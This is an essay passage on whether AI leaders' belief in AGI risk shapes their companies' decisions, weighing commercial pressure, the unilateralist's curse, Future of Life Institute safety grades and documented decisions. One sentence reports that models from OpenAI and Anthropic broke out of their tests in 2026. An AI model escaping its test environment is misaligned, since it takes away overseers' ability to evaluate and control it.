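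Money explains the pace of the companies' releases much better than it explains their founding. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which was an unlikely way to get rich, and Amodei left a senior job there to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic's co-founders have since pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though the remaining fifth would still be an enormous fortune. Once a company needs billions of dollars a year for computing power, it must keep its investors happy whatever its founders believe. Sutskever and Leike's team for controlling superintelligence at OpenAI lasted less than a year, and Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web.

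Belief in AGI may matter most by raising the stakes of a race that companies would have started anyway for money. Coca-Cola and Pepsi also compete, but the company in second place usually still has a good business. An AI company whose leaders think the first AGI will settle the future expects second place to be worthless or fatal, so it has a reason to take risks that a drinks company would not. Fear of China has the same effect. Marks names both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the reasons companies continue, and the two are hard to separate.

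Some researchers are also driven by curiosity. When Hinton was asked in 2015 why he continued his work despite fearing how governments would use it, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had come to terms with the possibility that it wouldn't, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". His remark is the clearest case of a leader accepting the risk for a personal reason, which was curiosity rather than salvation.

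Selection could produce a reckless industry even if most people in the field were cautious. Suppose building superintelligence is a mistake and ten groups could try. If each has only a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Those who run AI companies by definition decided to go ahead, so their attitudes are weak evidence of how AGI beliefs affect people in general. Many who share the beliefs became academics or campaigners, or left, as Coxon did.

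Founders may also like risk more than most people, but the evidence is mixed. A 2001 meta-analysis by Stewart and Roth found that entrepreneurs were somewhat more willing to take risks than managers, especially entrepreneurs who wanted their firms to grow. In 2004, Miner and Raju added more studies and found no such pattern.

### Comparing the companies

If belief in AGI's dangers makes companies more careful, or more reckless, the companies whose leaders hold it should differ from the others. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. These were some of its overall grades in December 2025:

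| Company | What its leaders have said | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 25% chance of a very bad outcome | C+ |
| OpenAI | Altman: probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: signed a 2023 statement that extinction from AI should be a global priority | C |
| xAI | Musk: 10–20% chance of AI ending humanity | D |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist: such fears are "complete B.S." | D |

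The three companies with the highest grades all have leaders who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, which suggests that this belief encourages caution. But Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone in the industry, and xAI's grade is as poor as Meta's. In March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months.

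The comparison has other problems. Companies score higher on the index for publishing plans to prevent catastrophe, and people who don't expect a catastrophe have little reason to write such plans. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it shares the worry whose effects are in question. Meta was also releasing models for anyone to download, a business decision that makes some safeguards impossible. Mistral, whose chief executive dismisses AGI as talk about God, would be a useful comparison, but the institute did not grade it.

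A good grade for safeguards also doesn't guarantee low risk, because a careful company with highly capable models may pose more danger than a careless one with weaker models. The models that broke out of their tests in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades, because those companies had built models able to do it. No company in the index received better than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. The believers are the ones trying to build it, but they hardly differ from the sceptics on that measure.

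### Decisions on the record

Good evidence that a belief led to a decision would be an earlier document in which the decision-maker gives the belief as a reason. Such a document exists for OpenAI's founding. The public evidence is nearly as good for Anthropic's choice to withhold Claude in 2022, but it is the company's own account from a year later. Amodei also gave a reason for the slowdown of September 2026, but he published it amid public outrage and just before a share sale.

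Altman's dismissal doesn't meet the standard, because the documents point to concerns about his honesty as the reason. OpenAI's pace of releases, the end of its superintelligence team and the founding of xAI don't meet it either. Belief may have influenced all of them, but money and competition would be enough to explain each one, and no known document shows whether belief played a part. The companies' internal messages might, and Musk's lawsuit has shown how much such messages can reveal.

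In the decisions that are documented, the recorded belief is a fear that someone else will build a dangerous machine or misuse a powerful one. None of these documents shows a leader accepting a stated chance of extinction in return for immortality or abundance, which is the tradeoff in Bostrom's model. Musk's remark that the good outcome outweighs the bad comes closest, but he made it at a conference a year after founding xAI.
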